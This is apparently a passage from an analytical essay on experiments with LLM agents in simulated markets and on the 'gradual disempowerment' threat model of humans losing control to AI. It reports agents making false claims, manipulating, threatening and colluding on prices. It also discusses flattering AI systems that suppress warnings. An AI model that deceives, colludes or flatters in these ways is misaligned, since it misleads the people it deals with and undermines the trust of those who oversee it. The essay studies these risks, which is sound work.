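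Selection can work without agents noticing their payoffs. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) provide the best example in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, because they kept the model fixed, changed the market's rules and included a control without selection. Each market had 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which differed only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, they all answered the same arithmetic problem. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with instructions reworded from those of one of the five most profitable survivors.

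In one market, agents lost 500 units for a wrong answer, so they had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, they paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote, but lost nothing for mistakes. The control had no money, and the experimenters replaced two agents at random each round. They ran each version ten times.

| Market | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
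|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for length | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Agents that write out their working get more sums right, so charging for length removed the more accurate agents. By the end, some instructions in that market included the words "Silence is mandatory". The control's rise in accuracy was not statistically significant, but it suggests that random rewording alone may improve accuracy. That would make the fall to 10% a stronger result, because selection had to overcome this drift.

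Like the random traders of 1993, these agents had no information about their market, including that they could go bankrupt. None had the goal of giving wrong answers. In the market that charged for length, an agent that used 443 tokens to get its sums right would lose 343 units a round and go bankrupt in its third round. This supports Critch's view that selection can defeat good conduct by individual agents. Alchian would have predicted the same result in 1950, given the payment rule and the greater length of careful answers. Paying only for correct answers would be an obvious remedy.

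Rivalry plays only a small part, because whether an agent goes bankrupt depends only on its own balance. Agents compete only to have their instructions copied. A single company would get much the same result if it tried many instructions and kept the cheapest without checking the answers.

### Different models in the same market

If competition produces the same outcome whichever agents take part, replacing one model with another should make little difference. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models that ran rival vending machine businesses for a simulated year. The models were told to run a profitable business, and their instructions didn't mention honesty or deception. Of 2,583 emails between the businesses, 12.6% contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to fix prices. The rate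 ranged from 3.5% for one model to 38.1% for another, though some models sent few emails.

Whether this outcome is agent-agnostic depends on how precisely it is defined. All 20 simulated years included at least one such email, whichever models took part. But the rate of misconduct differed elevenfold between models, which matters much more to anyone choosing a model to run a business.

The emails also contain a possible control loop. When a business had recently received a misaligned email from another, the odds that its next email to that business was misaligned were 1.65 times as high. For a model that otherwise misbehaves in 10% of its emails, this means a rate of about 15.5%. Such a loop could spread bad conduct from one model to another, but Li and colleagues didn't intervene to test whether the first email caused the second. Many of the false claims may be mistakes, since the available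 records of the models' reasoning confirmed bad intent in only 33 of 218 cases.

They compared businesses with and without competitors on results such as profits and days survived, but not on misconduct. Profits averaged $1,447 with competitors and $3,076 without. A business with no competitors has nobody to send such emails to, so their design can't show whether rivalry increased misconduct.

Models differed much less in the bidding contest in *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026). Six models bid for contracts, and each made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single-round bids, even without permission to deceive. The outcome appears not to depend on the agent, though the measure could hide large differences because the rates are close to the maximum and a bidder that exaggerates once counts the same as one that invents its whole record.

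Changing the agents' motives can alter the outcome even when the market and the model stay the same. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studied sellers who know better than their customers what the customers need, as mechanics do. GPT-5.1 sellers became less dishonest when the experimenters gave them some concern for others. The mix of agents can also matter. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of identical agents that valued future profits kept prices above the competitive level. Mixing different kinds of agents weakened this collusion, although mixing models of different sizes did not.

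### An experiment that would separate the two explanations

A better experiment would vary both competition and alignment. Half the sellers would work alone, and each customer would either buy from the seller or buy nothing. The other half would compete with separately trained models. In each half, some sellers would start from a model trained for honesty and others from the same model without that training. All would then train on their sales. The experimenters would adjust prices so that a typical pitch succeeded equally often with and without rivals, because a difference in how often sellers earned a reward could by itself affect their honesty.

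The table gives invented results, in false claims per 100 pitches, for three possible explanations.

| Explanation | Poorly aligned, alone | Poorly aligned, with rivals | Well aligned, alone | Well aligned, with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward for approval does the work | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Rivalry makes poor alignment worse | 10 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Rivalry overrides alignment | 10 | 20 | 1 | 20 |

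The second row resembles Rohin Shah's reading of the disaster stories, in which both coordination and alignment have to fail. Only the third row would be evidence of a process that continues even when its agents' goals change.

The experiment would need roughly 36,000 pitches per group, instead of 1,024, to reliably detect a difference as small as Llama's rise from 2.28% to 2.60%.

Counting only false claims would also bias the test against Critch, because it would miss failures among honest agents. Faithful agents can still fail together, as the boards and their managers did, and *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes language models that drained a shared energy reserve through individually harmless choices. The experimenters should therefore also measure a shared loss, such as the money sellers waste on honest advertisements that only win customers from each other.

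Finally, the experimenters should replace failing sellers with copies of successful ones in some of the markets, to test whether well-aligned sellers die out even if none of them changes. To separate rivalry from selection, they could in some markets remove every seller that misses a fixed sales target, and in others remove the sellers with the lowest sales. A seller's survival would depend directly on how well its rivals did only in the second kind of market.

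## Gradual disempowerment, where the players and the rules change too

Unlike the models in those markets, real companies can lobby against a fine and persuade their customers to want something else. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the most developed successor to Critch's idea, describes a loss of human control in which AI changes the economy, the state and people's preferences at the same time. As in Critch's stories, nobody plans the outcome and no AI system has to seek power, but the paper identifies a cause.

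### Institutions that need people

Kulveit and colleagues offer two reasons why economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems can't run without human work and thought. Companies have to pay workers, and governments have to keep enough people alive, productive and willing to obey. If AI can do everything people do for these systems, people lose the protection that comes from being needed.

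The economic step is standard economics. Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Wages settle at the cost of the computing power that would do the same job, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. If 50 units of computing power could replace everybody's work, and the economy has another 50 units running, labour earns half of all income. If the units running grow to 4,950, labour earns 1%, even if nobody's wage has fallen.

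For the state, Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European rulers granted their subjects rights because they needed taxes and soldiers for war. They also point to rentier states, which live off income such as oil revenue and so have less reason to listen to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and automated its army would need its citizens even less.

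Culture depends on people in a similar way. A belief that left its followers unable to work or feed themselves usually died out with them. If AI systems produce and spread most ideas, an ideology that harms humans could flourish anyway.

People who lose ground in one of these systems can normally use another to recover. Workers who lose their jobs, for example, can vote for a tax on the companies that dismissed them. But Kulveit and colleagues expect those companies to use their growing wealth to influence the law and public opinion, which would make such a tax harder to pass. Governments that depend on the companies for revenue would also have less reason to impose it.

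*Gradual Disempowerment* concludes that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes the same point in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. As he reads the scenario, it doesn't require AI systems to misunderstand their instructions, rebel or collude. A company can stop benefiting anyone even when its AI systems do exactly what it wants.

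### What a named cause adds

Critch's definition leaves the user to specify an outcome and a loop, and Kulveit and colleagues specify both. The outcome is that people lose influence over all the main institutions, and the loop is that organisations that keep people involved in their decisions lose to those that don't. They also explain what has held the loop back until now, which gives a condition under which their claim fails. One reader of a later exchange about the paper observed that if people remained economically indispensable, even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic.

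If governments are responsive because they need their citizens, they should become less responsive as they rely less on citizens' work, whichever party or family rules. Oil states offer a partial historical test. Even they need nurses, police officers and soldiers, so no country has yet done without its citizens' work altogether. Many oil states are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, and political scientists still dispute whether oil causes autocracy.

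Systems that reinforce each other can also preserve people's influence. Tom Davidson, a researcher who has studied how AI might help a small group seize power, asked why the three systems wouldn't keep each other good, since they start out good. Voters who own property can protect it through the state, and rich consumers can pay for the culture they like. The paper's argument requires automation to push all three systems in the same direction at once, hard enough to overcome this mutual support.

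### Who would collect the profits

Davidson mainly criticized the paper for not explaining how everyone would lose power. He found no version of the scenario that disempowered everyone, rather than most people, without relying on misaligned AI and was about as plausible as a power-seeking AI or an AI-assisted coup. He accepted that all humans might lose power even if alignment were solved, but guessed that this was about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. If those dangers had a 20% probability, his ratio would imply 2% for this one, which would still justify some research.

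His economic argument starts from the conclusion of Restrepo's model. If wages shrink to almost nothing, nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, and the owners are human. Even if AI systems earned wages, they are easily copied, so competition would push their wages down to the cost of running them and leave them little to save. A government could tax whatever remained.

An example from the online discussion of the paper shows the difference between losing a job and losing ownership. One company spends $5,000 a month on a human worker and $5,000 on five AI workers. Its rival spends all $10,000 on ten AI workers. If each worker produces the same amount, the rival gets the output of ten workers for what the first company pays for six, and investors prefer it. Competition has eliminated the human employee, but people may still own both companies.

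The economist Tyler Cowen also objected that people would own the AI systems and so control them. Mowshowitz answers that many owners will let their systems act independently because this is more efficient. But an owner can stop supervising a system and still keep its profits. Davidson noted that he could compete by letting his AI systems make as much money for him as possible without oversight. As with the shareholders of the Production Web, the story needs a reason why the money would stop reaching the owners.

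On culture, Davidson distinguished supply from demand. He argued that even if AI systems write nearly everything people read, writers of any kind will have to please people as long as people have the money. He also expected people who benefited from their reading and habits to gain status, and others to copy them.

Davidson conceded much more on politics, accepting that a government that doesn't need its citizens' work may well stop looking after them. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* similarly argues that AI that replaces labour gives society less incentive to care about people and entrenches those who already have power. But Davidson saw no reason why a few dozen people at the top of leading states and companies would compete so fiercely that they lost power too. If alignment were solved, they would have truthful advisers to warn them, as Carl Shulman had argued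 against Critch's stories.

### Davidson's own version of the scenario

Davidson then tried to make the scenario as strong as he could. In his version, about 20 companies build advanced AI, several blocs of countries develop their own, and hundreds of other firms adapt the systems for customers. The systems don't seek power but are somewhat misaligned. Anyone who wants to keep up has to use AI that gives them a little of what they want but spends more than 99% of its effort on worthless goals of its own.

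People develop ideologies that excuse this. They decide that an AI has as much right to its goals as they have to theirs, or that the world in twenty years is none of their concern. Customers prefer systems that flatter them, so companies stop selling ones that give unwelcome warnings. People who see the danger start fewer AI companies, and their share of the world shrinks.

The leaders fail to stop it partly because there are hundreds of them and partly because they expect to live comfortably. Treaties are also hard to verify. One country's AI can't confirm that another country's AI will keep a promise without examining its code and training data. The second country refuses to allow this because nobody has verified the first country's AI either.

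This version depends on misalignment, so better alignment would prevent it. In another version, developers know how to make AI honest, but honest systems sell badly. Eventually even company owners and governments believe their flattering systems are truthful, and nobody powerful gets a warning. Davidson found these arguments more convincing than he had expected, but still thought the danger small, because AI has to be truthful wherever customers can check what it says, and companies have strong reasons to want honest systems for themselves.

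The variant is the better reply to Shulman because it explains why leaders might lack truthful advisers even when it is possible to build them. Researchers could also measure the process it describes by tracking whether the systems that win customers are more or less willing to give bad news than the ones they replace.

### How much a contest could waste

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that people wouldn't need to cooperate to avoid disempowerment. Shareholders, directors and officials all want to keep their power, so each would refuse an arrangement that gave it away. Their rivalry might waste resources, but they would still own whatever was left. He asked why anyone should expect the rivalry to waste a substantial fraction of everything people own. He granted that such an equilibrium was possible in principle, but said the paper didn't make a plausible case for it.

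A defender of the paper offered a simple model. Two teams, each made up of people and AI, compete, and only the more powerful team survives the week. Team A tells its AI to gain as much power as possible. Team B does the same but insists that its people stay in charge. The defender predicted that team A would survive, but that no people would be in charge of it.

Greenblatt replied that team B's AI could gather power in the same way and let its people use it later, as Shulman's Eudaimonians would. The only extra cost would be keeping them alive, which he considered cheap because feeding everyone takes about 1% of today's GDP. A critic answered that living as comfortably as people do now would take closer to 100%. But all of today's GDP would be only 1% of an economy that had grown a hundredfold.

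Greenblatt gave team B a random lead of between minus three and plus three months, to remove the assumption that one small advantage decides everything. If alignment is solved, B's chance of winning is almost 50%. If it isn't, B stops for a month to work on safety, which he assumed succeeds half the time. B then finishes first only if its lead was more than a month, a 2/6 chance, so it wins with a safe system in 1/6 of cases.

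Greenblatt thought team B would have to pause for safety work only once, whereas he took his opponent to expect repeated pauses. In his model, if B has to stop for a month with each new generation of AI and team A never does, then after three generations B has no chance of finishing first. Evidence on whether safety work takes less time from one generation to the next would therefore help settle the disagreement. But Greenblatt did not count a loss by B as gradual disempowerment, because in his account B loses by failing to align its AI, and A's people never cared about staying in control.

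His demand about waste has an answer in economics. In a standard model of lobbying, named after Gordon Tullock, contestants spend money to win a prize, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. In equilibrium, where no contestant gains by spending less alone, *n* equal contestants together spend (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize's value. Two contestants spend a total of 50 on a prize worth 100, and ten spend 90.

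A self-interested contest can therefore waste most of what is at stake, but no more than that, even if every contestant's AI is faithful. People contest a few subsidies and contracts when property is secure, but they may end up contesting nearly everything they own if AI weakens property rights.

### Nominal owners and faithful institutions

The main issue in Jan Kulveit's replies to Davidson is whether ownership stays secure. People who live off their shares depend on the state to enforce their claims. Davidson pointed out that they already do. Another defender of the paper answered that someone who loses their savings today can still earn a wage, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. So the loss would be much harder to survive for people who live off their shares.

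Kulveit also argued that income can go to people in name only. In medieval England the king had a real say over customs duties and could spend the money. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects taxes in the king's name, but he doesn't control them. A commenter objected that English kings didn't lose their power gradually. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and others overthrew James II. Later monarchs knew of those examples and gave way peacefully. The history supports Kulveit's claim that formal and real power can separate, but it doesn't suggest that people losing power fail to notice.

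In a second argument, Kulveit expects governments and large companies to align their AI with the institution itself, whose leaders often serve it more than they control it. If a government's AI serves the government as a whole, officials may come to approve whatever it proposes. If it serves the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee the first outcome and change the system's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal aim of protecting its people.

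Kulveit's clearest example, which doesn't involve politics, is a foundation that a rich philanthropist sets up to advance science. AI runs it entirely, and it keeps the patents on its discoveries and reinvests the income. No person has any say in it, because people would be less reliable guardians of the mission, and the founder can't change the mission later. The AI does exactly what its founder asked, yet no person receives the income or controls the wealth. If such foundations reinvest everything while people spend part of their income, selection by growth rates gives the foundations a growing share of wealth, at a speed that depends on the difference in savings.

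This is the best counterexample to Davidson's assumption that capital income goes to humans, and it needs no deception or disobedience. But an owner has to give the money away first. This leads to general disempowerment only if many owners do so, or if a few foundations' wealth grows much faster than everyone else's for a very long time. A law against trusts without living beneficiaries would prevent it.

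In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, an essay about these discussions, Kulveit complained that people move the difficulty from one system to another, like the pea in a shell game. When asked what protects humans' economic position, they point to the state, and when asked what protects the state, they point to another system that is supposed to be in trouble too. Davidson's argument about culture has this weakness because it assumes humans stay rich, but his argument about leaders avoids it because it rests on what a small group would do to keep power it already holds.

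### Economic models that let the rules change

Kulveit's *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* criticizes economics more broadly. Most economic models assume that courts enforce property rights, that people know what they want, and that the competitors can be counted. Advanced AI might undermine all three assumptions. An AI system can copy itself or merge with another, so the number of players may be unclear. People dealing with much cleverer systems may be like five-year-olds, whose parents can change their wishes just by pointing out consequences.

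To show how quickly such doubts add up, he supposed an analysis ignores ten considerations, each with a 40% chance of reversing its result. If the ten are independent, the analysis holds in only 0.6% of possible worlds. Davidson thought most objections to one such analysis came down to two, that AI might be misaligned and that institutions might break down. With two independent doubts, each with a 40% chance of reversing the result, the analysis would hold in 36% of possible worlds.

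Some economists do model changes in the rules, as Kulveit granted. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's book *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) came up in the debate over Critch's post. They argue that liberty lasts only where the state and society are both strong and each keeps pace with the other. A state that gets too far ahead becomes despotic, while one that is too weak leaves people living with feuds or oppressive custom. AI that strengthens the police and makes strikes harmless would push a country towards despotism, and a reader of the book could predict this without any concept of agent-agnostic processes.

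Their earlier work on why European elites extended the vote supplies the mathematics. As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose a country produces 100, and a successful revolution would destroy 20 and leave 80 to the citizens. If a revolution has a 50% chance of success and failure leaves them with nothing, it is worth 40 to them, so the rulers must offer at least that much to prevent one. Rulers can break a promise of money once the crowds go home, but the vote is harder to take back, so citizens demand it and frightened rulers grant it.

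If an automated army cuts the chance of success to 5%, the rulers need to offer only 4, and they may then also find it worthwhile to withdraw the vote. In this model, political rules are an outcome of the game, and they change for the reason Kulveit and colleagues give.

The model also gives a reason to act early against a gradual danger, although Davidson suggested that dealing with one could wait, since people would understand it better as it developed and could use AI to help. He also proposed giving everyone capital, funded by taxes on AI, and letting them spend only the income from it. Citizens can get such a scheme more easily while their refusal to cooperate is still a serious threat. Once it no longer is, they would depend on the goodwill of the people who could cancel the scheme.

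Preferences can change inside a model too. The economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier study how children get some values from their parents and others from society. Suppose each child has a 50% chance of adopting its parents' view and otherwise picks up a view from the surrounding culture. If 90% of people want humans to stay in control, 90% of their children will too. But if AI produces 80% of the culture, and all of that favours handing over control, the share falls to 54% in the next generation, then 32%, then 19%.

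If the AI-produced culture instead matches what its audience already thinks, the share stays at 90%. This is where Davidson and Kulveit disagree. Davidson expects AI to produce what buyers already want, while Kulveit expects its output to determine what they want. One commenter compared AI to Voltaire, whom French aristocrats read even though he attacked their order, because few defenders of aristocracy were as witty. The commenter argued that when wit costs little to produce, even a side with 1% of the funding might produce enough to compete.

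| What changes | A model of the change | What the model holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | Restrepo's growth model | Who owns capital and whether the state protects it |
| Who has political power | Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the vote | What people want |
| What people want | Bisin and Verdier's account of upbringing | Who has wealth and power |

Gradual disempowerment clearly goes beyond an equilibrium analysis that keeps the rules fixed, but its advantage over these three models is smaller. Each model holds fixed something that another treats as changing, so an analyst who used only one at a time could miss how a loss in one area speeds up a loss in the next. Kulveit and colleagues start from those connections and trace them to a single cause. An analyst could then build the connections into an equilibrium model, and Bisin and Verdier have since modelled culture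 and institutions together.

None of the three models shows rulers losing power along with everyone else. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elites keep the 96 they no longer have to share. For all humans to lose power, the scenario still requires misaligned AI, owners who give their wealth away, or cultural change that leads rulers to step aside willingly.

### People who fight back

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences raises a different objection, that the public in such scenarios is too passive. He examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and finds that all the feedback in them makes matters worse. Both describe a society sliding into catastrophe without serious opposition.

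He expects opposition because people act on what they believe a technology will do to them. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Events would also unfold differently in different countries. The European Union's tradition of protecting workers might soften the shock, while the Chinese government can control both the technology and what people hear about it.

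Jedlička calls an upheaval caused by the expectation of extremely powerful AI a "social singularity". Such an upheaval could come before the technology and prevent it. A forecast of disempowerment might then alarm people enough that they stop it from happening, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can cause a run that makes it fail.

His description of the paper is a little unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider people using the state and culture to defend their position, but argue that companies will gradually win both over. His historical examples are also weak evidence that resistance works. He concedes that the machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect, and Britain mechanised anyway. But he is right that the outcome depends on how strong the opposing feedback is, and the scenarios include no estimate of that.

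A simple model with both kinds of feedback shows what is missing. Let *x* be the influence people still have, as a fraction of what they have today. Automation removes a fraction *r* of it each year. People push back harder the more they have lost, but they need influence to do it, so each year they regain *kx*(1 − *x*), where *k* measures how well they resist. The two balance when

*rx* = *kx*(1 − *x*), which means that *x* = 1 − *r*/*k*.

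If *r* is 4% and *k* is 10%, people end up with 60% of their present influence, whatever level above zero they start from. If AI raises *r* to 12%, their influence falls to zero, even though they resist throughout. It would also fall to zero if *r* stayed at 4% but surveillance and persuasion reduced *k* below 4%. So the resistance Jedlička describes and the decline Kulveit describes can both be real, and the result depends on which is faster.

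In the United States, local opposition has blocked some data center projects, and in November 2026 voters also opposed data centers in local ballots. The public is not passive, and it can restrict an industry that has far more money than the campaigners.

However, opponents mainly complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, harms that people notice at once. A slow loss of influence may not motivate the same voters. A company that loses a vote in one town can also build in another, so local victories may change where data centers are built without reducing their number. The votes also took place while governments still needed their citizens' work and taxes, so they don't contradict Kulveit and colleagues, who expect resistance to weaken later.

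Local government is an early test of that prediction. Loudoun County in Virginia already gets a large part of its tax revenue from data centers, while most counties still rely mainly on taxes on their residents' homes and spending. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, officials should give in to residents' objections less readily as their county comes to depend more on data centers, whichever party runs it.
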